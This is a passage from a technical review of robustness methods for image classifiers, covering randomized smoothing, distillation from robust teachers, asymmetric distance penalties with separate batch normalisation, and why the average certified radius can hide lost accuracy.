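They also protected LLaVA-1.5, a language model that accepts images. A feature certificate cannot guarantee its answers because the model has no simple decision boundary, so they measured accuracy under attacks that could change every pixel value by up to 16/255. On a ten-class task, the strongest attack reduced the ordinary model's accuracy from 92.4% to 3.8%. With smoothing over eight noisy copies and the added module, accuracy was still 92.4% without an attack and 87.2% under the strongest one. Smoothing alone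 gave 70.4% under that attack. An attack of this size can have an ℓ2 length above 20, far beyond any certified radius in the paper, so this protection is purely empirical.

### Distilling features from a robust teacher

Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) uses it to improve networks with deterministic certificates. For these certificates, a verification program tries to prove that no permitted change to an image can alter the label. Verification uses no noise or vote, and a completed proof has no failure probability. Here, each pixel value may change by at most a fixed amount, such as 2/255.

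Adversarially trained networks withstand attacks well, but a verifier can rarely prove their robustness within a reasonable time. Networks that are easy to verify tend to be less accurate. De Palma therefore trains a student network by pulling its features for attacked images towards an adversarially trained teacher's features for the clean originals. The teacher stays fixed and the student also learns from class labels, so a collapsed representation would do badly on both parts of the loss.

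The underlying training method, CC-IBP, mixes the logits for an attacked image with the worst logits that interval bound propagation allows. De Palma mixes the features in the same way. If α is the share given to the intervals, l_i and u_i are the ends of the mixed range for feature i, and t_i is the teacher's value, the penalty is

Σᵢ max((l_i − t_i)², (u_i − t_i)²).

Suppose a feature is 1.0 for the attacked image, its interval runs from 0 to 3, and the teacher's value is 0.8. With α = 0.1, the mixed range is 0.9 to 1.2, and the penalty is 0.4² = 0.16. Using only the attacked image would give 0.04, and using the full interval would give 4.84.

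The table shows percentages averaged over six training runs. Standard accuracy here is base accuracy, because there is no vote. TinyImageNet and ImageNet64 contain shrunken ImageNet pictures, with 200 and 1,000 classes respectively.

| Dataset | Pixel limit | Distillation | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | No | 79.83 | 69.03 | 63.51 |
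| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Yes | 81.59 | 70.62 | 64.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | No | 54.13 | 36.06 | 34.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Yes | 55.18 | 36.40 | 35.05 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | No | 41.31 | 30.00 | 26.45 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Yes | 43.86 | 32.30 | 27.61 |
| ImageNet64 | 1/255 | No | 26.41 | 16.75 | 13.56 |
| ImageNet64 | 1/255 | Yes | 28.62 | 18.35 | 14.12 |

Distillation raised standard accuracy by 1.1 to 2.6 points and certified accuracy by 0.2 to 1.2 points. The certified gain at 8/255 is within the variation between runs. De Palma chose the settings on the evaluation images, as is common in this field. Distillation involved more choices because it also required selecting a teacher, so its gains may be slightly overstated. On TinyImageNet, training the teacher and the student took almost 70% longer than training without distillation.

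The teacher did not need good certificates. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the verifier certified 64.4% of 500 test images for the student but only 1.2% for the teacher. The teacher's resistance to attacks did matter. When the teacher was trained only on clean images, the student's standard accuracy was almost the same (81.48% instead of 81.55%), but its certified accuracy fell from 64.60% to 62.52%, below the 63.50% reached without distillation.

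Features also worked better as targets than logits, which gave 80.61% standard and 63.65% certified accuracy. The treatment of worst cases seems to matter little at this pixel limit, since matching the student's and teacher's features on clean images alone gave 81.52% and 64.50%. These comparisons each come from a single training run.

### Base accuracy across the three methods

Only De Palma reports the base accuracy of the certified network itself. Adding distillation to certified training recovers some of the accuracy that certified training alone loses, but the students remain 3 to 23 points below their teachers.

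Feature-space Smoothing leaves the original encoder unchanged, so switching off the protection restores its base accuracy. With the protection on, accuracy in the 50-class test was 6 to 10 points below clean accuracy. The LLaVA classification test showed no loss, but it used less noise and only ten classes.

The only ImageNet accuracy that Lei and colleagues report for rRCM from a single run on clean images is 72.7%, measured with the linear head before fine-tuning. For the final networks they report only smoothed accuracy, so their results do not show whether fine-tuning on noise lowers base accuracy.

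None of the three papers compares its method with a clean-to-noisy distance penalty added to ordinary classifier training on the same network. Lei and colleagues show that their pre-training gives much better certified accuracy than MoCo-v3 (a standard contrastive method) with added noise, but they do not report results for rRCM fine-tuned without the consistency penalty, which would help separate the effects of the two stages. Xia and colleagues do not compare their frozen encoders with encoders retrained on noisy images.

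The papers also don't compare smoothing with deterministic certificates, but a rough comparison is possible. On CIFAR-10, changing all 3,072 pixel values by 2/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 0.43, so an ℓ2 certificate at radius 0.5 covers every such change. The results are fairly close: the rRCM network at σ = 0.25 has 61.4% certified accuracy at that radius and 83.6% smoothed accuracy, while De Palma's distilled network has 64.4% certified and 81.6% standard accuracy. The rRCM network is a large transformer that needs 100,000 runs to certify an image. The distilled network is a seven-layer convolutional network that needs one run to classify an image and up to ten minutes of verification to certify it.

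## Why the distance penalty can lower base accuracy

A distance penalty does not always lower base accuracy. Stability training left it unchanged on ImageNet, while every penalty that Dai and colleagues tried in their twelve-attack experiment lowered it by more than one percentage point. In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on clean CIFAR-10 images and on copies with adversarial changes of up to 16/255 per pixel. Adding a KL penalty between the predictions for the clean and adversarial images lowered base accuracy from 93.70% to 68.86% and raised accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, from 0.48% to 23.60%.

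Some of that drop may be unavoidable if the network is to become robust, since it had almost no robustness without the penalty. Waseda and colleagues, who study adversarial training with a distance penalty, argue that some of the drop is avoidable. They give two causes: the penalty pulls clean representations towards damaged ones, and some layers normalise clean and attacked inputs together.

### Two directions of pull

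Their starting point is cross-entropy on the clean and attacked images plus a symmetric penalty on the distance between the two representations, z and z′. They split the penalty in two:

D(z, z′) = ½[D(z′, sg(z)) + D(sg(z′), z)],

where sg is a stop-gradient. The first half moves the attacked representation towards the clean one. The second half moves the clean representation towards the attacked one.

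In a network with one linear layer, z = Wᵀx and z′ = Wᵀ(x + δ) = z + Wᵀδ. The first half reduces Wᵀδ, the effect of the attack. The second half pulls z towards z + Wᵀδ, so the clean representation gains a shift that comes from the attack and not from the image.

Suppose the representation is a single score, z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which is positive when the network is right. Both weights are 1 and the clean image is (1, 1), so z = 2. The attacker can change only the second feature and sets it to −0.5, which reduces the score to 0.5. The table shows the result of one gradient step on the squared distance between the two scores, with a step size of 0.1.

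| Part of the penalty used | w₁ | w₂ | Clean score | Attacked score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before the step) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Attacked towards clean | 1.15 | 0.925 | 2.075 | 0.688 | 1.39 |
| Clean towards attacked | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.70 | 0.425 | 1.28 |
| Both | 1 | 0.775 | 1.775 | 0.613 | 1.16 |

The second half of the distance penalty lowers w₁, the weight of a useful feature that the attacker cannot change. It narrows the gap mainly by shrinking everything, and even the attacked score gets worse. When both halves are active, the second half's reduction in w₁ cancels the first half's increase. However, the gap closes fastest with both halves, so removing the second half also weakens the penalty.

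### Opposing gradients

Two losses have a gradient conflict when the dot product of their gradients is negative, so a small gradient step that reduces one increases the other. Waseda and colleagues found that, with the symmetric penalty, over 40% of parameters received opposing gradients from the penalty and the classification loss. The share was around 50% when they varied the batch size.

These percentages are weaker evidence of conflict than they seem, because two unrelated gradients would also disagree in sign for about half of the parameters. The average cosine similarity between the gradients was 0.06 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which also suggests that they were nearly unrelated rather than strongly opposed. Tests of each half separately give better evidence. Using only the second half produced strong conflict, while using only the first raised the average similarity to 0.68.

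Methods other than reducing conflict can also improve robustness. In *ExGrad* (2026), a solver set the weights of the gradients in adversarial training and repeatedly gave the clean-image gradient a negative weight. Subtracting a little of that gradient improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, whereas just removing it was not enough. The subtraction also shifted the balance between accuracy on clean and attacked images.

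### Mixed normalisation statistics

The second proposed cause is batch normalisation, a standard layer in image networks. For each feature, it subtracts the batch's mean, divides by the batch's standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and offset. At prediction time, it instead uses running averages of the means and variances from training.

Suppose a feature averages 0 on clean images and 2 on perturbed ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Normalising the groups separately would put both averages at 0. An even mixture of the two has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1.41, so normalising them together puts the clean average at −0.71 and the perturbed average at 0.71. Neither group has the mean of 0 or the standard deviation of 1 that the layer is supposed to provide.

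*Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) reported that clean and adversarial images produce very different running statistics. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019) proposed an additional normalisation layer for adversarial images. Waseda and colleagues found that the running means fluctuated less when each kind of input had its own layer.

Later experiments cast doubt on this explanation. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, trained ResNet-50 on clean and attacked ImageNet images. Robustness fell to almost zero even with layer and group normalisation, which calculate their statistics from one image at a time and so cannot mix the two kinds. Giving each kind of image its own scale and offset fixed the problem, even in batch normalisation with shared statistics.

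Zhang and colleagues used separate statistics and learned parameters for clean and attacked images on CIFAR-10, with no distance penalty. The table shows base accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent. Where the statistics or parameters are separate, the network uses the version for attacked images at test time.

| Separate for clean and attacked images | Pixel limit 8/255 | Pixel limit 16/255 |
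|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.06 / 7.03 | 93.70 / 0.48 |
| Statistics only | 85.49 / 42.96 | 55.91 / 10.64 |
| Scale and offset only | 81.86 / 44.63 | 60.02 / 23.43 |
| Both | 82.77 / 46.19 | 61.84 / 23.14 |

At 8/255, the limit that Waseda and colleagues use, either change provides most of the robustness. At 16/255, the scale and offset matter much more. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network is learning two tasks, one for clean accuracy and one for robustness. Separate parameters can ease the conflict between these tasks, but a KL penalty can too. With the penalty, a network with no separate parameters was about as robust at 16/255. Waseda and colleagues duplicate the whole normalisation layer, so their results do not show which part of it helps.

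### Stop-gradient, predictor and separate normalisation

Waseda and colleagues combine three remedies in a method called AR-AT (asymmetric representation-regularised adversarial training):

- A stop-gradient on z removes the second half of the penalty.
- A predictor, a small network with two linear layers, transforms z′ before the comparison with z. The attacks change as the network's weights change, and the predictor absorbs some of this variation. The final classifier does not use it.
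- Clean and attacked images pass through separate batch normalisation layers during training but share all the other weights.

The stop-gradient makes the clean representation the target even when it is a poor one. *The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend* (2022) points out that matching the clean prediction gives the wrong guidance when the network misclassifies the clean image.

*Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) notes that separate normalisation creates a problem at test time, when it is not known whether an image is clean or attacked. AR-AT avoids choosing between the two sets of layers by using those trained on attacked images for every input. These layers gave 87.93% base accuracy and 52.13% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. With the layers for clean images, the same network had 92.84% base accuracy and 1.98% accuracy under the attack.

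Waseda and colleagues tested the stop-gradient and the separate normalisation by adding each to the symmetric penalty, without the predictor. WRN-34-10 is a larger network. Each cell gives base accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent.

| Dataset and network | Symmetric penalty | Stop-gradient only | Separate normalisation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.93 / 46.50 | 82.47 / 45.21 | 84.35 / 47.96 | 85.51 / 49.30 |
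| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 86.25 / 41.17 | 86.60 / 42.04 | 87.13 / 47.31 | 88.27 / 47.98 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 60.23 / 19.66 | 61.55 / 20.15 | 62.41 / 22.45 | 67.04 / 22.25 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | 61.70 / 20.72 | 61.82 / 19.76 | 62.72 / 24.32 | 67.87 / 24.46 |

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, removing the conflict alone lowered both accuracies, even though the stop-gradient raised the average gradient similarity from 0.06 to 0.68, the highest in the experiment. Waseda and colleagues explain that a weaker penalty lets the clean and attacked features move further apart, which worsens the mixing in the normalisation layers.

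Separate normalisation improved both base accuracy and accuracy under attack in every setting. Adding the stop-gradient raised base accuracy by a further 1.1 to 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 to 5.2 points on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack hardly changed. The stop-gradient therefore seems to protect base accuracy mainly when the normalisation is separate, and gradient similarity predicts the final result poorly.

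The predictor's benefit is less certain. When added to the other two remedies, it raised base accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.51% to 86.29% according to one table in the paper, or to 87.23% according to another. Accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at 49.30%. Without the stop-gradient, the predictor slightly lowered accuracy under the PGD attack.

More stable features did not make the classifier better. The symmetric penalty gave an average cosine similarity of 0.9985 between clean and attacked features, but a plot of the clean features showed poorly separated classes. The similarity was 0.9450 for AR-AT, barely above the 0.9423 for adversarial training with no penalty. A stronger one-sided penalty did not always lower base accuracy. Raising its weight from 10 to 120 lowered base accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.90% to 86.46% with ResNet-18, but raised it from 89.21% to 91.39% with WRN-34-10.

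### TRADES and distillation

TRADES, one of the losses compared with UniT, applies the penalty to predictions instead of representations. As *SORA* (2026) sets it out, the loss is

L(x; y) + β max over δ of KL(F(x) ‖ F(x + δ)),

where F gives the class probabilities and the usual setting on CIFAR-10 is β = 6. The second term rewards making the same prediction under attack, whether or not it is correct. Increasing β puts more weight on robustness and less on base accuracy. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), TRADES was more robust than ordinary adversarial training in most of the combinations tested.

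Distillation methods use a second network for the clean images. LBGAT trains the main network to match, on attacked images, the second network's logits on clean ones. ARREST starts from a network trained on clean images and fine-tunes it on attacked ones, while keeping its representations close to the original network's. Each cell in this comparison by Waseda and colleagues gives base accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy in per cent.

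| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.77 / 42.42 | 55.82 / 19.50 | 86.06 / 46.26 | 59.83 / 23.94 |
| TRADES | 81.25 / 48.54 | 54.74 / 23.60 | 84.33 / 51.75 | 57.61 / 26.88 |
| LBGAT | 85.00 / 48.85 | 65.87 / 23.19 | 88.19 / 52.56 | 68.17 / 26.92 |
| ARREST | 86.63 / 46.14 | – | 90.24 / 50.20 | 73.05 / 24.32 |
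| AR-AT | 87.82 / 49.02 | 67.51 / 23.38 | 90.89 / 50.77 | 72.51 / 24.18 |

*Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training* (2025) says that AR-AT achieves much better clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 without losing robustness. Compared with TRADES, this is true with ResNet-18, but with WRN-34-10, AR-AT's accuracy under attack was 1.0 point lower on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 points lower on CIFAR-100. Averaging AR-AT's weights over the course of training raised its AutoAttack accuracy with WRN-34-10 to 54.03% on CIFAR-10 and 27.31% on CIFAR-100, but Waseda and colleagues did not apply weight averaging to TRADES or LBGAT.

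The table also shows that the distance penalty accounts for little of the lost accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report 94.0% base accuracy for a ResNet-18 trained only on clean CIFAR-10 images. Adversarial training without a penalty lowers this to about 84%, and with the symmetric penalty it is 82.93%. In the other three settings, base accuracy was higher with the symmetric penalty than with adversarial training alone, possibly because the loss with the penalty also includes cross-entropy on clean images.

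Waseda and colleagues suggest that distillation works partly because it uses a separate network, so the penalty cannot damage the clean representations, and clean and attacked images never share a normalisation layer. In their experiments, the symmetric penalty gave more robustness when the two kinds of image had separate networks. The frozen targets in Xia and colleagues' modules and De Palma's distillation also prevent both problems.

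They also made TRADES one-sided with a stop-gradient, and added separate normalisation and a classification loss on attacked images. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, base accuracy rose from 81.25% to 85.62%, while accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at about 48.5%. Base accuracy was 82.13% without the stop-gradient and 80.90% without separate normalisation, so most of the gain required both. LBGAT scored about the same as the full version.

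### From attacks to Gaussian noise

All of these results come from adversarial training and attacks on a single run of the network. AR-AT also did well against attacks of ℓ2 length 0.5, with 92.10% base accuracy and 68.25% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, but these are not certified accuracies. There appears to be no published test of either remedy in a smoothed classifier trained with a distance penalty. Lei and colleagues use a stop-gradient when pre-training rRCM, but that stage has no classification loss for the penalty to conflict with.

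The one-layer example suggests there is less conflict under Gaussian noise. For a score z = w · x, the gradient of the second half with respect to w is −(w · δ)x. This gradient averages to zero because Gaussian noise has mean zero, whereas an attacker chooses δ to push the score in a harmful direction. The first half has an average gradient of σ²w, which shrinks all the weights proportionally, as weight decay does.

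Real networks are not linear, so noise can still shift the average representation. For example, a ReLU unit outputs 0 when its input is 0, but adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 to the input raises its average output to about 0.40. It is an open question whether such shifts cause as much conflict as attacks do.

A stop-gradient might protect base accuracy without improving the certificate. It trains the outputs for noisy copies to match the clean output, much as stability training does. In Jeong and Shin's CIFAR-10 experiments, stability training gave a slightly smaller average certified radius than Gaussian training at all three noise levels.

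Separate normalisation may suit smoothing better than it suits adversarial training, because the defender adds the noise and so always knows which inputs are noisy. The vote could use the normalisation layers for noisy inputs, and a single run on the original image could use the layers for clean ones, but the certificate would cover only the vote. Smoothing could also have a greater need for separate normalisation, because it uses strong noise. Zhang and colleagues found that random noise of size 16/255, about 0.06, changed the normalisation statistics about as much as an attack of the same size. The usual values of σ are 4 to 16 times as large.

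The closest experiment is by Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Transferability for Randomized Smoothing*. They pre-trained a network on ImageNet pictures with varying amounts of noise, including none, then fine-tuned it only on clean CIFAR-10 images. With batch normalisation, base accuracy was 98.3% but certified accuracy at radius 0.25 was only 12.3%. With layer normalisation, the figures were 98.0% and 71.4%. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low certified accuracy with batch normalisation to the change from mixed statistics in pre-training to clean ones in fine-tuning. The experiment shows that the choice of normalisation can determine whether a network keeps its certified accuracy after clean fine-tuning, but it did not include a distance penalty or test separate layers.

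Another experiment measured how much base accuracy depends on seeing clean images in training. The networks used the same noise in pre-training and fine-tuning, and the figures are percentages on CIFAR-10.

| Training noise | Base accuracy | Smoothed accuracy | Certified at radius 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| σ = 0.25 | 82.7 | 89.7 | 78.6 |
| σ = 0.5 | 64.1 | 74.2 | 62.3 |
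| σ = 1.0 | 38.8 | 52.2 | 42.1 |
| Mixed, including none | 97.9 | 88.7 | 77.6 |

The networks trained at a single noise level were less accurate when classifying a clean image directly than when voting over noisy copies of it. Adding clean images and other noise levels to the training raised base accuracy by 15 points compared with training only at σ = 0.25, and lowered certified accuracy by only one point. A smoothed classifier can therefore have low base accuracy because its network was not trained on clean images, even without a distance penalty. An experiment on the penalty would need to control for this.

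### Noise that hides the class

Neither remedy can restore information that the noise has destroyed. Suppose two breeds of dog have clean representations +1 and −1, and the noise hides every difference between them. The network's output for a noisy copy then cannot depend on the breed. The average squared distance to the clean representations is smallest when every noisy copy is placed at 0, and it is still 1. A symmetric penalty can reduce this distance further only by moving +1 and −1 closer together, which makes the breeds harder to distinguish in clean photographs too.

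With a stop-gradient, the penalty no longer pulls the clean representations together directly, though it may still do so through the shared weights. The base classifier could then distinguish the breeds, but the vote would still have no basis for choosing between them, so certifying the correct breed would remain impossible.

An attack can make useful features unusable with a much smaller change to the input than random noise would need. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a theorem in which a classifier can be very accurate by combining many weak features, but every robust classifier has to ignore them. For example, suppose 100 independent features average 0.2 in one class and −0.2 in the other, each with standard deviation 1. One feature alone identifies the class 58% of the time, and the average of all 100 does so 97.7% of the time. An attacker who shifts every feature by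 0.4 towards the other class reduces the latter figure to 2.3%. If another feature is right 90% of the time and the attacker cannot change it, a robust classifier has to rely on that feature, so its accuracy is 90%.

Gaussian noise shifts the features in different directions, so most of it cancels out in the average. The 100 features still identify the class 96.3% of the time at σ = 0.5 and 92.1% of the time at σ = 1.0. Much stronger noise, at σ = 5, lowers accuracy to 65%. Moderate smoothing noise may therefore leave a network more useful detail than adversarial training does, which is another reason not to assume that the accuracy losses from adversarial training carry over to smoothing.

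Jeong and Shin's MNIST experiments at σ = 1.0 show the effect of enforcing too much agreement by increasing the weight λ of their consistency penalty. The figures are percentages.

| λ | Smoothed accuracy | Certified at radius 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.4 | 10.8 |
| 5 | 95.0 | 20.6 |
| 20 | 92.5 | 26.8 |
| 30 | 87.4 | 29.9 |
| 35 | 81.6 | 31.4 |
| 40 | 11.3 | 11.3 |

Up to λ = 35, the network gained large certified radii on some images but stopped classifying others correctly. At λ = 40, accuracy was 11.3%, which is the share of 1s in the MNIST test set, so the network was probably classifying every image as a 1.

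Several losses limit this pressure. UniT's floor and Nguyen and colleagues' class-level alignment leave small movements unpenalised, and Jeong and colleagues' confidence-aware method stops training on the noisy copies that are hardest for the network. Waseda and colleagues' remedies change which representation moves, so they could in principle be combined with any of these losses.

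## How robustness scores can hide lost accuracy

Some training losses give certain images larger certified radii but make the classifier mislabel others. Whether this counts as progress depends on the choice of score. Many comparisons of smoothed classifiers rely on the average certified radius, which can rise even when fewer images get the correct label.

### The average certified radius

For n test inputs, the average certified radius is

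(1/n) Σᵢ Rᵢ × [1 if the smoothed classifier labels input i correctly, otherwise 0].

The average certified radius equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. Zhai and colleagues used it to evaluate MACER because the curves of two classifiers often cross, so neither is better at every radius. But classifiers with the same average can differ in accuracy. A classifier with a radius of 0.6 on each of ten images averages 0.6. So does one with a radius of 1.0 on six images that misclassifies the other four, which count as zero. Smoothed accuracy is 100% for the first and 60% for the second.

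Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 papers on smoothing from major conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of these changed the base network and claimed the best results to date. Seven of the ten based that claim on the average certified radius alone, without higher certified accuracy at every radius.

### A constant classifier with an unlimited score

Sun and colleagues prove that a classifier that always returns the same label can have an arbitrarily large average certified radius. Its certified radius is the largest that N samples allow, σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)), which grows without limit as N increases. If it always returns the most common of K classes, it is correct on at least 1/K of the inputs, so its average is at least 1/K of that radius.

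The number of samples can also change the ranking of two classifiers. An example by Sun and colleagues uses σ = 1, α = 0.001 and two equally common classes. One classifier always predicts the same class, and the other correctly labels 90% of the noisy copies of every input.

| Noise samples N | Constant classifier | 90% correct on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
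| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

With more than 200 samples, the constant classifier always has the higher average. At the standard 100,000 samples, its average is about 1.9 and the other classifier's is about 1.3, even though the constant classifier mislabels half the inputs and the other mislabels none.

A constant classifier is less likely to get a misleadingly high robustness score when there are more classes. Jeong and Shin's collapsed MNIST network, with 11.3% accuracy at σ = 1.0, would have an average certified radius of about 0.43, far below the 1.417 that Zhai and colleagues report for Gaussian training.

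### The slope of the radius

A less extreme version of the problem affects ordinary classifiers. Sun and colleagues treat p_A as the base classifier's accuracy on noisy copies of an input, so here it is the probability of the correct label. They call an input easy if p_A is above 0.5 and hard if it is below.

To find how fast the radius grows with p_A, let t = Φ⁻¹(p_A), so that R = σt and p_A = Φ(t). The derivative of Φ is the normal density φ, so a small change dt changes p_A by φ(t)dt and R by σdt. Dividing the second by the first gives

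dR/dp_A = σ/φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A)).

| p_A | Φ⁻¹(p_A) | Density φ | Slope of the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.399 | 2.5σ |
| 0.90 | 1.28 | 0.175 | 5.7σ |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 0.0267 | 37.5σ |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 0.00337 | 297σ |

Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76. In a two-class problem, raising p_A from 0.1 to 0.4 adds nothing to the radius. Raising it from 0.45 to 0.55 corrects a wrong label but adds only 0.13σ, about a sixth of the gain from 0.99 to 0.999.

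As Sun and colleagues point out, these slopes do not show that easy inputs are the easiest to improve. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 means removing nine-tenths of the remaining errors. The imbalance also depends on how improvement is measured. When the logit margin under noise is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s, the radius is σμ/s. Raising μ/s by 0.1 then adds 0.1σ to the radius of any input with p_A above 0.5, however easy it is. By this measure, the main bias is that inputs with p_A below 0.5 get no credit.

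Part of that bias comes from the simpler radius formula, which certifies nothing when the winning label has less than half the vote. According to Delattre and colleagues, the full formula helps most at high noise levels, where the votes are more spread out.

### Lower accuracy on hard inputs

Sun and colleagues compared specialised training methods with Gaussian training on CIFAR-10. They used four noisy copies of each image for Gaussian training, as is standard for the specialised methods. Each cell gives the average certified radius, then smoothed accuracy in per cent.

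| Training | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.486 / 81.3 | 0.562 / 68.7 | 0.534 / 51.5 |
| MACER | 0.529 / 78.7 | 0.680 / 64.7 | 0.760 / 39.5 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.544 / 73.4 | 0.684 / 65.3 | 0.790 / 43.7 |
| Consistency | 0.547 / 75.8 | 0.716 / 64.1 | 0.757 / 45.7 |
| CAT-RS | 0.562 / 76.3 | 0.757 / 62.3 | 0.815 / 43.2 |

Every specialised method has a larger average radius but lower smoothed accuracy than Gaussian training. The distributions of p_A show that this happens because these methods leave more images with p_A near 0 as well as more near 1.

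The ImageNet results mostly agree. At σ = 0.5, smoothed accuracy was 57.2% with Gaussian training, 55.0% with consistency regularisation and 53.6% with SmoothAdv. At σ = 1.0, however, CAT-RS and Gaussian training both reached 43.6%. Sun and colleagues did not include MACER in this comparison.

Zhai and colleagues reported the opposite result for MACER on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, with a smoothed accuracy of 81% against 75% for Gaussian training. Their hyperparameter tests suggest that this baseline was weak. Smoothed accuracy was 82% with 16 noisy copies per image and the radius hinge switched off, so the gain over the baseline seems to come from other parts of the training procedure, such as the extra noisy copies and longer training, and not from the hinge.

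Sun and colleagues also measured emphasis by computing the average length of the loss gradient for easy and hard inputs at σ = 0.5. Inputs with longer gradients tend to influence training more.

| Training | Easy inputs | Hard inputs | Ratio of easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 10.10 | 22.67 | 0.45 |
| Consistency | 14.99 | 19.32 | 0.78 |
| SmoothAdv | 5.60 | 5.62 | 1.00 |
| CAT-RS | 30.45 | 7.12 | 4.28 |

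Gaussian training puts more weight on hard inputs because their loss is larger. CAT-RS does the opposite, which is consistent with its design: it drops the hardest noisy copies and adds an adversarial term for images the network already handles well. The ratio only roughly predicts the final score, since consistency regularisation has a lower ratio than SmoothAdv but a larger average radius.

### Training without the hard inputs

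If the average certified radius rewards work on easy inputs, a method that openly ignores hard ones should score well. To test this, Sun and colleagues made three changes to Gaussian training:

1. After 60 or 70 of the 150 passes through the CIFAR-10 training data, they discarded every image whose p_A was below 0.4 or 0.5, depending on σ. This removed 9% of the images at σ = 0.25, 20% at 0.5 and 42% at 1.0.
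2. They sampled the remaining images more often if their estimated radius was larger. With the settings used, the easiest images appeared up to about 1.6 times as often as the hardest.
3. For each noisy copy that the network labelled correctly, they searched for noise of the same length that caused an error, and trained on that noise instead.

The average certified radius was 0.564 at σ = 0.25, 0.760 at 0.5 and 0.844 at 1.0, higher than any other method's in the CIFAR-10 comparison. The first two leads are negligible. At σ = 0.25, the mean over three training runs was 0.561 (standard deviation 0.002), compared with 0.562 for CAT-RS. The lead at σ = 1.0 is much larger than the variation between runs. On ImageNet, a version without the second change achieved 85% to 97% of the best earlier method's gain over Gaussian training.

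Tests of the individual changes complicate the explanation. Each cell again gives the average certified radius and smoothed accuracy.

| Change to Gaussian training | σ = 0.25 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.486 / 81.3 | 0.534 / 51.5 |
| Discarding hard images | 0.515 / 81.2 | 0.665 / 46.8 |
| Sampling easy images more often | 0.512 / 81.3 | 0.695 / 49.9 |
| Searching for harmful noise | 0.537 / 76.7 | 0.690 / 47.3 |
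| All three | 0.564 / 76.6 | 0.844 / 42.0 |

Some training images may be so hard to classify under noise that the network gains nothing from them. At σ = 0.25, discarding hard images left smoothed accuracy almost unchanged and raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 50.0% to 53.7%. The accuracy loss at this noise level came instead from the search for harmful noise. At σ = 1.0, however, discarding hard images lowered smoothed accuracy by 4.7 points.

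### The distribution of p_A

Sun and colleagues recommend replacing the average certified radius with the distribution of p_A over the test set, estimated from many samples, such as 100,000. One classifier is then better than another if, for every p between 0.5 and 1, a larger share of its inputs have p_A of at least p. Such a classifier does better at any radius and with any number of samples.

Published certified accuracies already contain much of this information. If sampling error is small, certifying a radius of r requires p_A to be at least Φ(r/σ), so certified accuracy at r is the share of inputs with p_A at or above that value. The table applies this conversion to the CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.5. The last column shows the method that combines all three changes.

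| p_A at least | Radius | Gaussian | Consistency | CAT-RS | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 68.7 | 64.1 | 62.3 | 59.3 |
| 0.69 | 0.25 | 57.6 | 57.6 | 56.8 | 54.8 |
| 0.84 | 0.5 | 45.7 | 50.3 | 50.5 | 49.6 |
| 0.977 | 1.0 | 23.7 | 35.9 | 38.5 | 38.9 |
| 0.9987 | 1.5 | 9.4 | 22.6 | 27.1 | 29.0 |

The method with the largest average radius is the worst of the four in the first two rows and the best in the last two. Gaussian training was generally the best method for p_A from 0.5 to about 0.65.

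The distribution also predicts results for other sample sizes without running the network again. At σ = 1.0, the method with all three changes has a certified accuracy of 36.5% at radius 0.5 with 100,000 samples and α = 0.001. With 100 samples and α = 0.01, an input needs a p_A of about 0.81 to be certified at that radius, and 31.6% of inputs reach it. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains that no general rule gives the size of this drop at a fixed radius, because the drop depends on how p_A is distributed for each model and dataset.

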